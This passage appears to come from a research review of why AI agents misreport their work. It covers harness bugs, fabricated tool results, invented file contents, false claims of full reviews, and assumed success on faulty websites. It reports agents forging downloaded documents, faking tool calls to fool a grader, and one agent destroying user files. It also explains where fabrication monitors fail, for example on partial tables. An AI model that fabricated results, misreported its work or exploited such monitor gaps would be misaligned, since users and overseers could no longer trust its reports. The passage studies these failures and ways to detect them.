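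Task success rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%, well within the variation between runs. Most of the mistimed steps therefore can't have determined whether the task succeeded, probably because OSWorld's screens are largely static and an agent has time to recover. On 49 web tasks with constantly changing pages, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%. The gain may be real, but a separate re-implementation of the fixed wait scored 33.3% on the same tasks, so scores on this set vary by more than the gain.

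A fixed wait also means that the agent sees nothing between screenshots. Li and Shi (2026), in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, blame this gap on taking one screenshot per step. They captured extra frames between steps and had the model describe them in text that stayed in its context. Across eight models, this made many dynamic tasks solvable that had been nearly impossible. Su and colleagues found no gain from the method on their 49 tasks, but they had removed the method's list of page elements and left out tasks that needed sound. Both results may be right, but they don't show which part of the method produced the gain.

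### Faults that need both halves

Some failures appear only when the harness mishandles a particular output from the model. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 255 of these in the issue trackers of Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the agent-building toolkits LangChain and CrewAI. They made up 8.4% of the bug reports with enough discussion to analyse. In 108 of them, the agent appeared to run normally and gave no warning that the result was wrong.

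One of the silent cases occurred in a long Codex session. After the agent had edited several files in a Java project, the harness summarized the conversation to save space, and the summary omitted the edits. The files were intact, but the agent no longer had a record of changing them. It made a new plan as if it had just started, which was reasonable given the summary, and waited for the user.

Users and developers often disagree about where to fix such bugs. In 66% of the 255 reports, users wrote a fix for the harness or complained about the harness. Developers merged a harness fix in 24% and explicitly attributed the problem to the model in 15%. In most of the rest, developers joined the discussion but didn't decide where the fix belonged.

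After Codex overwrote a user's changes to a file without asking, the user suggested that the harness record each file's version and check it before applying an edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level." Both positions have some merit. If the user changed the file after the agent last read it, the context held an old copy, and the model couldn't have known without rereading the file. A well-trained model might do that by habit before writing to a file.

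Chen and colleagues deliberately do not assign blame, while MALVA tends to attribute failures to the harness. When the phone agent AppAgent tried to tap element 70 on a screen with only 66 detected elements, Shao and colleagues recorded a harness defect because the software should have checked that the element existed. But the model had also made a mistake by choosing that element. A study of connecting software will naturally count missing safeguards, so the model was also at fault in some of the 335 failures.

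### Finding the faults in the code

Shao and colleagues built MALVAGuard, a program that checks an application's source code and prompts for their defect patterns without running them. It finds places where the code queries the model, reads the screen or performs an action, then checks for a matching safeguard nearby. In Skyvern, a browser agent, it found a function that performs an action and immediately returns "completed" without checking the page again. The researchers confirmed that the defect was real.

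The researchers tested the checker, MALVAGuard, on 20 further applications in which they had confirmed 112 defects by hand. It reported 150 defects, of which 86 were real (57.3% precision), so a developer would have to dismiss about three in every seven reports. It found 76.8% of the 112 confirmed defects and missed 26. Its true recall could be lower, because the applications may contain defects that the researchers did not find.

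The checker did best where the safeguard belongs right beside the operation. It caught every malformed tool call, altered parameter, oversized prompt and mishandled session in the test set. It did worse where the safeguard may be in another file, as with clicks bound to the wrong element, actions taken before their target is ready and loops that make no progress. It missed every case in which an agent kept working at a CAPTCHA or similar barrier, because those barriers appear only when the software runs. Many of its false alarms had a similar cause: the checker couldn't detect an existing safeguard from the code it was examining.

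*From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses an agent's log to trace a failure to the part of the harness responsible, then repairs that part. These repairs improved performance on four benchmarks by 6.3% to 18.4% without changing the underlying model. They cover much more than false observations, but the improvement confirms that some apparent limits of a model are really limits of its harness.

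### Commercial products

MALVA contains no closed products, and a company with more engineers and users may catch faults that a small open-source project misses. The public evidence is patchy. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 3,800 public bug reports on Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent), Codex and Gemini CLI, and traced 37.3% to errors in APIs, integration or configuration. That category is much broader than false observations, and these tools work mainly through commands and files rather than screens.

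On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's harness to clear the model's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. InfoQ (2026) reports that a bug made the clearing repeat on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, notes that users had been complaining of worse results for two months, and that Anthropic found three faults in the harness and none in the models. The clearing bug removed part of the agent's own history rather than misreporting a file or a screen. The agent seemed forgetful and repetitive, and users who couldn't see its context had little way of telling that the model wasn't to blame.

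## Why do agents report tool results and file contents they never received?

When a tool returns nothing useful, the model still has to write its next message. It can report that the result is missing, or it can fabricate one, such as a bank balance, the findings of a report or confirmation that an upload worked. The harness and the tools strongly affect how often the model fabricates results.

### What agents invent

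An agent may invent a tool result, such as a balance when the lookup came back blank, or file contents, such as the conclusions of a PDF that never opened. It may also invent a state of the environment or an action of its own, and these two are easy to confuse. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) defines both in a benchmark of 224 office tasks in replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. In a *state hallucination*, the agent fabricates a state, for example by writing that a file was created when it wasn't. In an *action hallucination*, it claims to have done something that doesn't appear in the record of its run.

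An agent invents a state when its request to create a file fails but it writes that the file is in the folder. If it writes "I created the file" without having sent the request, it has invented an action, and probably a state as well. Forgetting a file that exists is a different mistake, which Pysklo and colleagues class as a reasoning error.

In one test run, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had to create a "hub" in Box, an online file store, and add result files to it. Box opened hubs to outside programs in July 2025, after most of the tested models' training data ended, and the agent had no documentation. It found the eight files, then tried to attach one to a "collection", a different Box feature. Every field in the response was null. The agent listed the existing collections, found only one called "Favorites" and noted that this wasn't the one it needed. Its closing summary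 still reported that it had created the hub, added all eight files and verified the result, although it had never sent a request to create a hub.

With the documentation in its prompt, the same model created the hub, added the files and checked them. Across the benchmark, giving agents documentation for the service they were using lowered the share of runs with hallucinations, as labeled by a language-model judge, by 21 percentage points. So some fabrication starts when an agent doesn't know what to do next.

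### Missing values and missing error messages

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested how models respond when a tool doesn't return the value they need. They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, such as the balance of a particular account, which only a tool could answer. The harness forced the model to call the tool and always returned an unusable result. Two of the eight failure types returned an error status, while the other six returned the status "ok" with a missing or damaged value.

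The main model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a larger Gemini model sorted its answers. An answer counted as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning, or if it declined to answer and blamed an invented rule or limitation. The label describes the text, whatever produced it. The main analysis covers the 688 questions that asked for something the tool was supposed to provide. With a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the tool's value, 14.1% of the answers were dishonest, nearly all of them fabricated values. The rate depended heavily on what came back:

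| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Status "ok", value redacted | 45.3% |
| Status "ok", value corrupted | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", value out of date or expired | 18.6% |
| Status "ok", expected field missing | 14.0% |
| Status "ok", empty result | 8.1% |
| Status "ok", text cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Server error or timeout, labelled as an error | 0.0% |

The model probably fills the gap with a value that fits the context. A language model writes an answer piece by piece, and each piece has to fit everything before it. Here the user has asked for a balance, the tool is described as returning balances, the status indicates success, and the model has been instructed to answer based on the result. Once the model has written "The current balance is", an amount such as $4,182.30 fits well. If the context contains an error label, a sentence reporting the failure fits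 better.

But the 45.3% in the table overstates how often models make up convincing amounts, because Sethi and colleagues also count an answer as fabricated if it repeats the damaged content, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!". A model that gives someone's balance as "[REDACTED]" has failed to report the problem, but it hasn't invented anything, and the user will notice.

The prompt mattered less than the error label. Without the instruction to rely on the tool, the rate was still 10.2%. Sethi and colleagues also tested the standard prompts of three toolkits for building agents, and the rates ranged from 12% to 25%. None of the nine toolkits they examined included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

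Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9% when the model had to write a status line, either OK or FAILED, before its answer. With only an added instruction to check the result, the rate was 6.5%, so the model apparently needed a way to report failure as well as a reminder to look for it. However, every result in this benchmark was unusable, so these figures can't show whether the status line also makes a model reject good results.

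### Fragments that look complete

A damaged result can also give an agent enough material for a believable wrong answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested two sizes of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 30 multi-step tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. They made chosen tool calls fail in nine ways, across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, and a judge model compared each final answer with the known correct one.

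The agents reached the right answer in 45.6% of runs, often by finding another route to the data. They gave no answer or reported that the data was unavailable in 37.1%, and asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 17.3%. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers least often, in 5.5% of its runs, and the smaller Llama most often, in 25.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated one in 19.0% of its runs.

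Agents fabricated most often under a fault the researchers call partial success, where the tool returns part of the data and no error. They fabricated in 38.3% of these runs, and even DeepSeek-V4 did so in 27.2%. In one example, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported a total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. When the operating system denied permission to read a file, agents fabricated in only 15.3% of runs and reported failure or gave no result in 78.1%.

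To check that the content caused the difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading fragment, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after an explicit denial. In the mechanism the researchers call silent ingestion, the agent treats a fragment as the complete result, does correct arithmetic on it and reports the answer in the original question's wording. The answer is false because it claims to hold "across all rows", which nothing in the tool's output supported.

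This seems to conflict with Sethi and colleagues' results, where cut-off text was the least dangerous of the unlabelled failures, but they tested a different kind of truncation. They cut the response off before the one value the user wanted, so the omission was visible. Half a table looks like a complete, shorter table, and an agent can add up its rows with no sign that others are missing.

Most of the agents that fabricated results in tests by Kaynar and colleagues had encountered few visible failures, which counts against the theory that agents fabricate under pressure after many failed attempts. On persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for those that retried three or more times. This doesn't mean that retrying prevents fabrication. Calls that return partial results, the most dangerous fault, never fail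 visibly, so those runs always fall into the low-retry group. When Kaynar and colleagues looked only at denied permissions and failed logins, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

If the fragment contained no sign that rows were missing, a careful person would have made the same error, so it counts as a harness fault rather than a model fault. Some of the partial-success runs are probably of this kind. Others did contain a clue that an agent could use, because removing the model's written reasoning raised fabrication on this fault from 38% to 52%. With reasoning, an agent sometimes remarked that a result looked incomplete and held back.

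### A monitor that compares answers with tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor to catch fabricated answers before they reach the user. Once an error has appeared, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, watches the run and can send the agent a correction. When the agent submits a final answer, ordinary code checks whether its main values appear in any tool output. If the answer contains no checkable value, the code prompts the agent to restate it. The code also recalculates totals, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. After these checks, a language model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one asked. If the answer fails a check, the agent gets one chance to revise it.

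An earlier version asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 39 were correct and 46 were wrong. The model had no access to the correct answers, so it was close to guessing. Comparing numbers with tool outputs is easier, and code does it reliably for structured data.

With the full monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 also fabricated less, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points. The recalculation step sometimes calculated the wrong quantity for a task and rejected correct answers as a result, so these figures may understate the monitor's overall gains.

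The monitor works best when an agent reports a number that appears nowhere in the tool outputs, and much less well when a tool returns only part of a table. Fabrication on partial results fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and a version without the language-model check didn't reduce it at all. In 224 of the 324 partial-success runs, the monitor never acted because no error triggered it. The final checks can't help much either, since the returned rows are genuine and the sum is correct for those rows. To catch this error, a monitor would need the expected row count from an independent source.

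### Answers written before the tool runs

Sometimes the agent finishes its answer before the harness has run the tool, so it has no tool output. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) studied this with 13 mostly older models and simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. He counted a run as fabricated if no tool output arrived and the answer still stated a result that only a tool could have supplied.

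The rates ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. Most models had 200 runs, but three had only 50. The true rates are probably higher, because the simple rules used for the count missed about a third of the cases that a judge model flagged.

The cause was largely a quirk of the harness. The prompt instructed the model to write an action line, such as a request for the weather in Mumbai, and to give a final answer once it had the result. Nothing stopped the model after the action line, so it could go on to write the final answer with a predicted temperature. The harness checked for a final answer first, and if it found one, it ended the run without sending the weather request.

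Among the proprietary models, 469 runs contained no executed tool call, and in 462 of these the model had written the action and the final answer together. The judge's counts for each model add up to 272 fabrications, or 58% of the 469 runs. Some of the other answers contained only placeholders or refusals.

The results depend heavily on the interface. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. Gurram suggests using that format, ending the model's output after each action, or having the harness reject any answer that follows an action it hasn't run. Each of these would remove much of the problem without changing the model, so the 42.5% figure reflects the combination of model and harness.

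These runs can look successful. A crude scoring method that matched words in the answer against a description of the task passed 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's ordinary runs, because the answers named the right city or event. When Gurram checked the tools the model had called and the values it reported, 5.6% passed. The model had executed no tool in 94% of these runs.

### Unread and half-read files

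Invented file contents are harder to measure, since a summary can sound right whether or not the agent opened the file. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on 200 tasks that they couldn't properly complete. In one group of tasks, every file-reading tool returned an error, so the agents couldn't have read the files. On average, the models answered without mentioning the failure in 62.5% of these tasks. The rate ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model.

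In other groups of tasks, the agents could substitute a different file for the requested one. When the requested file wouldn't open but a readable file with a similar name was in the same folder, the agents used the second file without saying so in 54% of tasks. When the task was to download a document that didn't exist, they wrote one themselves and passed it off as the download in 45% of tasks. Some of these forged documents were medical records or policy reports, which the agents saved under the requested name and then read back as evidence for the next part of the task.

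Sethi and colleagues' model, in contrast, almost never gave a dishonest answer after a labelled error. But unlike their tasks, many of Guo and colleagues' required a reply in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, so the agent couldn't say that the file hadn't opened. When Guo and colleagues dropped the format for three of the models, undisclosed failures fell by 23 to 40 points. Together with the effect of Sethi and colleagues' status line, this suggests that an error message helps most when the reply format also lets the agent report the error.

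Newer models skip part of the assigned reading even when every tool works. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. Most ran in their makers' programming tools. All the files fitted within each model's context limit, and the prompt asked the agent to describe how it had scoped its review. The study counted a file as read if the agent received even one line unique to that file.

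Even so, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. A judge model then compared their reports with the record. The last three columns cover only the runs with unread files:

| Model | Read from every file | Falsely claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
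| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Smyth and colleagues classify 80% of reports as misleading, counting both the false claims and the reports that don't mention coverage. Both may mislead a user equally, but only the false claims, at 53%, are fabrications, because an agent that doesn't mention coverage hasn't claimed an action it never took.

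The agents' false claims were mostly about what they had read, not what they had found. They reported a defect planted in the files 83% of the time when all the evidence for it had reached them and 2% of the time when it hadn't. A false claim of a full review therefore tends to hide missed defects. Runs with such claims missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for runs in which the agent had read at least part of every file. In 18% of those runs, the agent had still received less than half of the lines.

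These rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues built large, interconnected collections because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also tuned the tasks mainly against Claude Opus, which may make Anthropic's models look worse.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness that records whether each of an agent's file reads was full or partial, and prevents the agent from overwriting an existing file it hasn't read in full. This rule protects the file but doesn't check the agent's final report, though a harness could use the same record to do that.

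### Mistake or deception?

One way to tell a mistake from a deception is to check the agent's own record. A false report is a mistake if it agrees with what the agent wrote and did beforehand, as when the agent takes half a table for the whole and reports the sum. It is a deception if it conceals a contrary fact in the record and makes the work look better than it was. Guo and colleagues define "upward deception" more loosely, as any report that makes a task look more successful than the record does. Their definition would include the half-table sum, although the agent concealed nothing.

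Much of the evidence fits the view that these false reports are mistakes. The model Sethi and colleagues tested reported every failure that carried an error label under their main prompt, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to hide failures. In Gurram's runs, the model wrote what it expected the tool to return, and the harness treated the guess as final. An instruction to be honest can't help an agent that hasn't noticed anything wrong, and when Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to state a value they hadn't obtained from a tool, fabrication on partial results didn't fall (it went from 38% to 40%).

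The same instruction did help when the failure was visible, cutting fabrication after a denied permission from 15% to 6%. Guo and colleagues saw larger drops, of 33 to 48 points, when they told three models not to guess and to report anomalies. So in many of these cases, the agent had the information it needed for a truthful report but didn't use it without the instruction. In one run from Guo and colleagues' logs, the agent's search for a dose of the blood thinner Xarelto printed "Dose found: None", but the agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

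Guo and colleagues think this behavior can arise without any aim to deceive, even though it looks like deception. Training rewards answers that look complete and helpful, and a tool error is often a single, easily missed line of text among many. A model with a strong habit of finishing tasks may continue past that line. The instruction could work by drawing attention to the error rather than by changing what the model is trying to achieve.

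The argument goes back to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. That month Transluce, a research lab, published an investigation of a pre-release version. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run some, in one case on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. When users challenged the claim, it defended it with more invented details. Transluce considered explanations involving both the model's training and the system around it. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't reward a model for admitting that it can't do something. The system also discarded the model's reasoning between turns, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it may have made up a plausible explanation.

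OpenAI's explanation, according to Smyth and colleagues, was that its graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. In response, it trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test that removed the images from questions about charts. o3 still answered confidently about the missing images 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The models had no images to misread, so any confident answer was a fabrication.

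The improvement didn't carry over evenly to other gaps. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 never concealed that a document it was supposed to download didn't exist. It often wrote a stand-in file but labelled it as synthetic. However, it answered without mentioning the problem in 62.5% of tasks where its file-reading tool broke and in 75% of tasks where the file lacked the needed information.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early attempt at a more general remedy, which trains a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken a shortcut. A model can only report what it can detect, so this training should work better for an agent that skipped twenty files than for one that mistook part of a table for the whole.

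The GPT-5.6 models came out after OpenAI's training against false claims, but they still claimed a full review in 48% of the runs where they had left files unread. Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had received less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had received almost all of it. This makes it less likely that the agents simply lost count in a long job, since that mistake should be most common when an agent has read nearly everything. Agents that hand files to helper agents may also pass on the helpers' claims without checking them.

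The paper suggests two ways training could explain these false reports. Graders may have favoured reports that claimed complete work, so the models learned to write them. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the models always did the work they reported, so nothing taught them to distinguish doing the work from saying they had done it. Training directly rewarded false reports only in the first case. The experiment observed finished models and didn't vary their training, so it can't show which explanation is right.

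Clearer evidence of deception comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, which found that agents expecting a grader to inspect their records had tried out ways of tampering with those records. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. Habitual gap-filling doesn't explain these well, because the agents were producing false evidence that they expected a grader to check.

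## Why do agents assume that an action succeeded?

Assumed success is when an agent continues or finishes as if an action had worked, even though the environment shows that it hadn't. For example, an agent clicks Submit, sees the page display "Saved", and tells the user that the job is done. The agent didn't fabricate the click or the message, but the server never stored the change, and the agent never opened the record to check. In 2025, Google's Gemini CLI destroyed a user's files after assuming that a failed command had worked.

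### The BreakingWeb experiment

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope when a website malfunctions. Its benchmark, BreakingWeb, runs on working imitations of seven kinds of site, including Gmail, Amazon, Reddit and the trading site Robinhood. It has 519 tasks, such as returning a product or marking five unread invoice emails as read. Each agent attempts every task twice, once on the normal site and once on a version with a fault, with the same instruction and conditions for success.

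The faults imitate ordinary problems: a near-identical product beside the right one, a temporary server error, a slow response, a button that doesn't respond to clicks, or a "Saved" message for a change that the server never made. Yin and colleagues included a fault only if a competent user could notice it and work around it with a few extra actions.

A program then grades each run by comparing the site's data on the server before and after. To pass, the agent must have made every required change and no forbidden ones, so an agent that marks only four of the five emails fails. The agent's closing message has no effect on the grade.

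Six of the agents read each page as a text interface tree. Three others, built on the same models, saw only screenshots. People attempted a balanced subset of 140 tasks.

| | Passed, normal site | Passed, faulty site | Declared completions that were wrong, faulty site |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text-based agents** | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 57% |
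| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 85% |
| **Screenshot-only agents** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.7% | 15.8% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1% | 13.1% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.2% | 5.6% | 94% |
| **People, first attempt** | 76.4% | 66.4% | |

The faults lowered the text-based agents' pass rates by 22.9 percentage points on average, compared with 10.0 points for people on a first attempt. When people repeated a task straight after a reset, the gap between the normal and faulty versions was 5.7 points. The comparison probably makes people look somewhat better than it should, because the participants were research collaborators on the project and probably knew that something might go wrong. Even so, they failed almost a quarter of the tasks on the normal sites.

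The text-based agents' pass rates fell by about 33 percentage points when recovery mainly required checking the result of an action, or abandoning a blocked route and trying another, but by 10 points when it mainly required waiting. People's first-attempt pass rate fell from 95% to 85% on the tasks that called for checking, though this is based on a small number of tasks.

Yin and colleagues sorted the failed runs by how they ended. In 75% of the text-based agents' failures, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. They call these belief failures. Another 18% were cases of overreach, where the agent made the required changes but also altered something it should have left alone. In the remaining 7%, the agent got stuck or gave up.

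Assuming that an action succeeded is only one cause of belief failures. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to order the best-value item among the top-rated kitchen products. The fault added several near-identical listings, and Opus ordered the wrong one. The order went through, but Opus was wrong about which product it had bought, so checking that the order existed would not have revealed the mistake.

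### A forged confirmation

The forged-success condition directly tests whether agents assume that an action succeeded. When the agent tries to change something, software between the browser and the server intercepts the request and discards it, so the server's data doesn't change. The software then returns an ordinary success response, sometimes with text that makes the page display a green "Saved" banner. After discarding a set number of requests, the software lets the next one through, so an agent that notices the problem can recover by trying again. The agent can notice it with one extra check, such as opening the cart after adding an item.

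The text-based agents failed 70% of their 504 runs under this condition. Failure rates ranged from 62% to 94% across models, and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest. Some of these runs would have failed anyway, because the same agents failed 44% of all tasks on the normal sites. But two other results link the failures to the forgery. In one breakdown of the tasks, pass rates fell by 51.5 percentage points where the only fault was a silent failure and by 4.8 points where it was a set of decoys. Yin and colleagues didn't assign these faults at random, so the tasks may also have differed in other ways. In a separate test with three agents, they raised the number of discarded requests from zero to three, and each agent's pass rate fell at every step.

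In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return a product on the Amazon imitation. It submitted the return, received the forged response, and declared the run finished at its fifth step without checking the order's status. The customer would have waited for a refund on a return that didn't exist. The model passed the same task on the normal site. On a benchmark with reliable websites, an agent that never checks its work can therefore get the same full marks as a more careful one.

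The website seems partly at fault, because a careful person who saw only the confirmation would have believed it too. But the agent chose what to look at. It could have checked the order's status on the site, and it had 35 of its 40 actions left. Its standing instructions also told it to verify that the task was complete before finishing, so a general reminder to check isn't enough.

Gemini did better when a fault produced a visible error. On the Robinhood imitation, it had to sell all the shares of its worst-performing holding and buy the best performer with the proceeds. The site rejected its first orders with real errors, and Gemini switched to a different order form. Then the site began returning forged responses with the status "pending", which appeared on the page. Gemini reported that it had sold all 92 shares and placed the purchase, but neither trade had gone through.

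### Stopping too early and repeating the same click

The 40-action limit cut off fewer than 1% of all the text-based agents' runs. The four text-based agents from Google and OpenAI ended 99% to 100% of their runs on faulty sites by declaring them finished, so more time would not have helped in those runs. More time also did little for the few runs that hit the limit. When Yin and colleagues repeated 36 failed Opus runs with 60 actions and a longer time limit, 28 failed again.

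Screenshot-only agents more often got stuck. In 57% of their classified failures, they never declared completion, and nearly all of these were loops in which the agent took the same action at least five times in a row. A looping agent acts as if its action hasn't worked yet, rather than assuming it succeeded. Loops made up 72% of the failures for Gemini and 63% for Opus. GPT-5.4 was an exception, as two-thirds of its failures were belief failures, and when it declared a run finished, it was wrong 94% of the time.

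This contrast probably has more to do with the agents' skill than with their reliance on screenshots. The screenshot-only agents passed 10% to 34% of the tasks on the normal sites, so many of them never got far enough to see a confirmation message, true or false. A screenshot-driven agent that can operate the interface behaves more like the text-based ones. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes one built on the model Qwen3.7-Plus and run on 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, with no planted faults. The agent scored 82.9%, above the human reference of 72.4%. Of its 71 failures, 64 ended with a claim of success, and only six ran out of steps. It had an action for reporting failure but never used it in about 9,100 model calls.

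### What the "false-positive rate" measures

In the table's last column, Yin and colleagues use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of declared completions that were wrong, which ranged from 54% to 85% for the text-based agents. The term normally means the share of failed tasks that an agent wrongly reports as finished, and the two can differ a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro declared almost every run finished whether it had succeeded or not, so its false-positive rate in the normal sense would be well above 90%.

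The 54% comes only from runs on sites with a fault, so it doesn't show that Gemini's completion messages are usually wrong in everyday use. On the normal sites, Gemini passed 72.1% of its tasks, so even if it had declared every run finished, only about 28% of those declarations would have been wrong. Kumar and colleagues, who planted no faults, found that their agent's completion claims were wrong 19.3% of the time, and those of a weaker open model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, 55.1% of the time.

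### How far to trust the 75%

The classification of failures has some weaknesses. Yin and colleagues excluded 250 of the text-based agents' 2,091 failed runs because they ended some other way, mostly without any declaration. All 250 came from the two Claude models, which were also the slowest, so many of these runs had probably run out of time. If they are included, belief failures make up 66% of all failures, but fewer than half of the failures for each Claude model.

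Belief failures also include cases where the agent made no false claim, because the only requirement is that it chose the "finished" action while a change was missing. An agent that used this action to tell the user honestly that the site had refused its request would count. Yin and colleagues have a narrower label for agents that took a false success at face value, but they apply it when the agent's last piece of reasoning contains a keyword such as "saved", "confirmed" or "done". The label would therefore match "I couldn't get this done" but miss "I have finished". The researchers treat only the combined count as reliable.

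A bigger objection is that BreakingWeb planted the faults itself. A "Saved" message on a real website is nearly always true, so an agent that trusts it will nearly always be right. BreakingWeb shows what agents do when a confirmation is false, but not how often real websites give false confirmations.

False confirmations also arise without anyone planting them. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent slightly malformed queries to the live commercial services of 27 companies. When the service's machine-readable description listed the permitted values, the service returned a proper error in all 111 cases. When only a sentence in the documentation listed them, 44 of 61 queries failed silently. In one search for people by job title, "vp" returned 28,417 results and "vice_president" returned none, both with the same success code. In another case, a company-size range written with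 a hyphen instead of a comma had no effect, so the search returned 160,884 people at companies of every size.

Twelve models then used these services for ordinary tasks. They noticed the silent failures in 12% of cases, and in 41% they told the user that something didn't exist when it did. Li and colleagues studied searches, where the agent changes nothing. Some of the researchers also work for the company whose platform they used to reach the services. Still, the failures came from real commercial software.

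Command-line programs can also mislead an agent. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 158 commands that normally stop to ask the user something, such as "Delete these files?" Many harnesses run commands with the input closed, so the commands can't receive an answer. Of the 156 commands with a valid result under that condition, 18 did nothing but still returned the code for success. Docker's clean-up command, for example, removed nothing, but an agent could reasonably conclude from the success code that the deletion had happened.

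The researchers built 15 tasks around such questions and gave them to five older open-weight models. With closed input, the agents falsely claimed success in 34 of 225 runs. When the harness kept the input open and reported which program was waiting and for what, false claims fell to 9 and completed tasks rose from 153 to 176. Better information alone accounted for much of the improvement, since the models were the same.

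The age of the models is another fair objection. All six in the main BreakingWeb comparison date from April 2026 or earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports gains in computer use, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September. The newer models would probably pass more of the tasks and so have fewer failures to misreport.

Newer agents still seem to have trouble recognising the failures that remain. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 command-line tasks failed by an agent running Kimi K3, a recent model. The agent wrote a final report for 35 of them, and in all 35 it said it had verified every requirement. The false claims of full file reviews that Smyth and colleagues found also came from recent models.

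Other failures can be more common than premature completion. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes a harness that stopped an agent if it left out a required progress marker. Missing markers ended 22.7% of the runs, while premature claims of completion ended 1.6%.

### Why agents don't look again

Agents assume success partly because the feedback they get may not show that an action failed. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) compares tools that run code with tools that search the web. Broken code usually produces an error, but a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. Without a sign that it is wrong, the agent treats having searched as evidence that its answer is right. A website that returns "Saved" gives the agent just as little information about whether its action worked, as did the unlabelled tool failures in the tests by Sethi and colleagues.

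Some agents claim success despite many signs that they are failing. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the agent's reasoning included phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles" in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful runs, which were much shorter. One agent wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported it as done. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception. These agents may declare completion simply because that is how they end a run.

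*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) raises the same possibility for agents that move around simulated spaces. Some reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to stop, and their behaviour alone doesn't reveal which. The opposite error was also common. InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it didn't report success and mostly kept moving. These models' decisions to stop seem only loosely connected to the state of the task.

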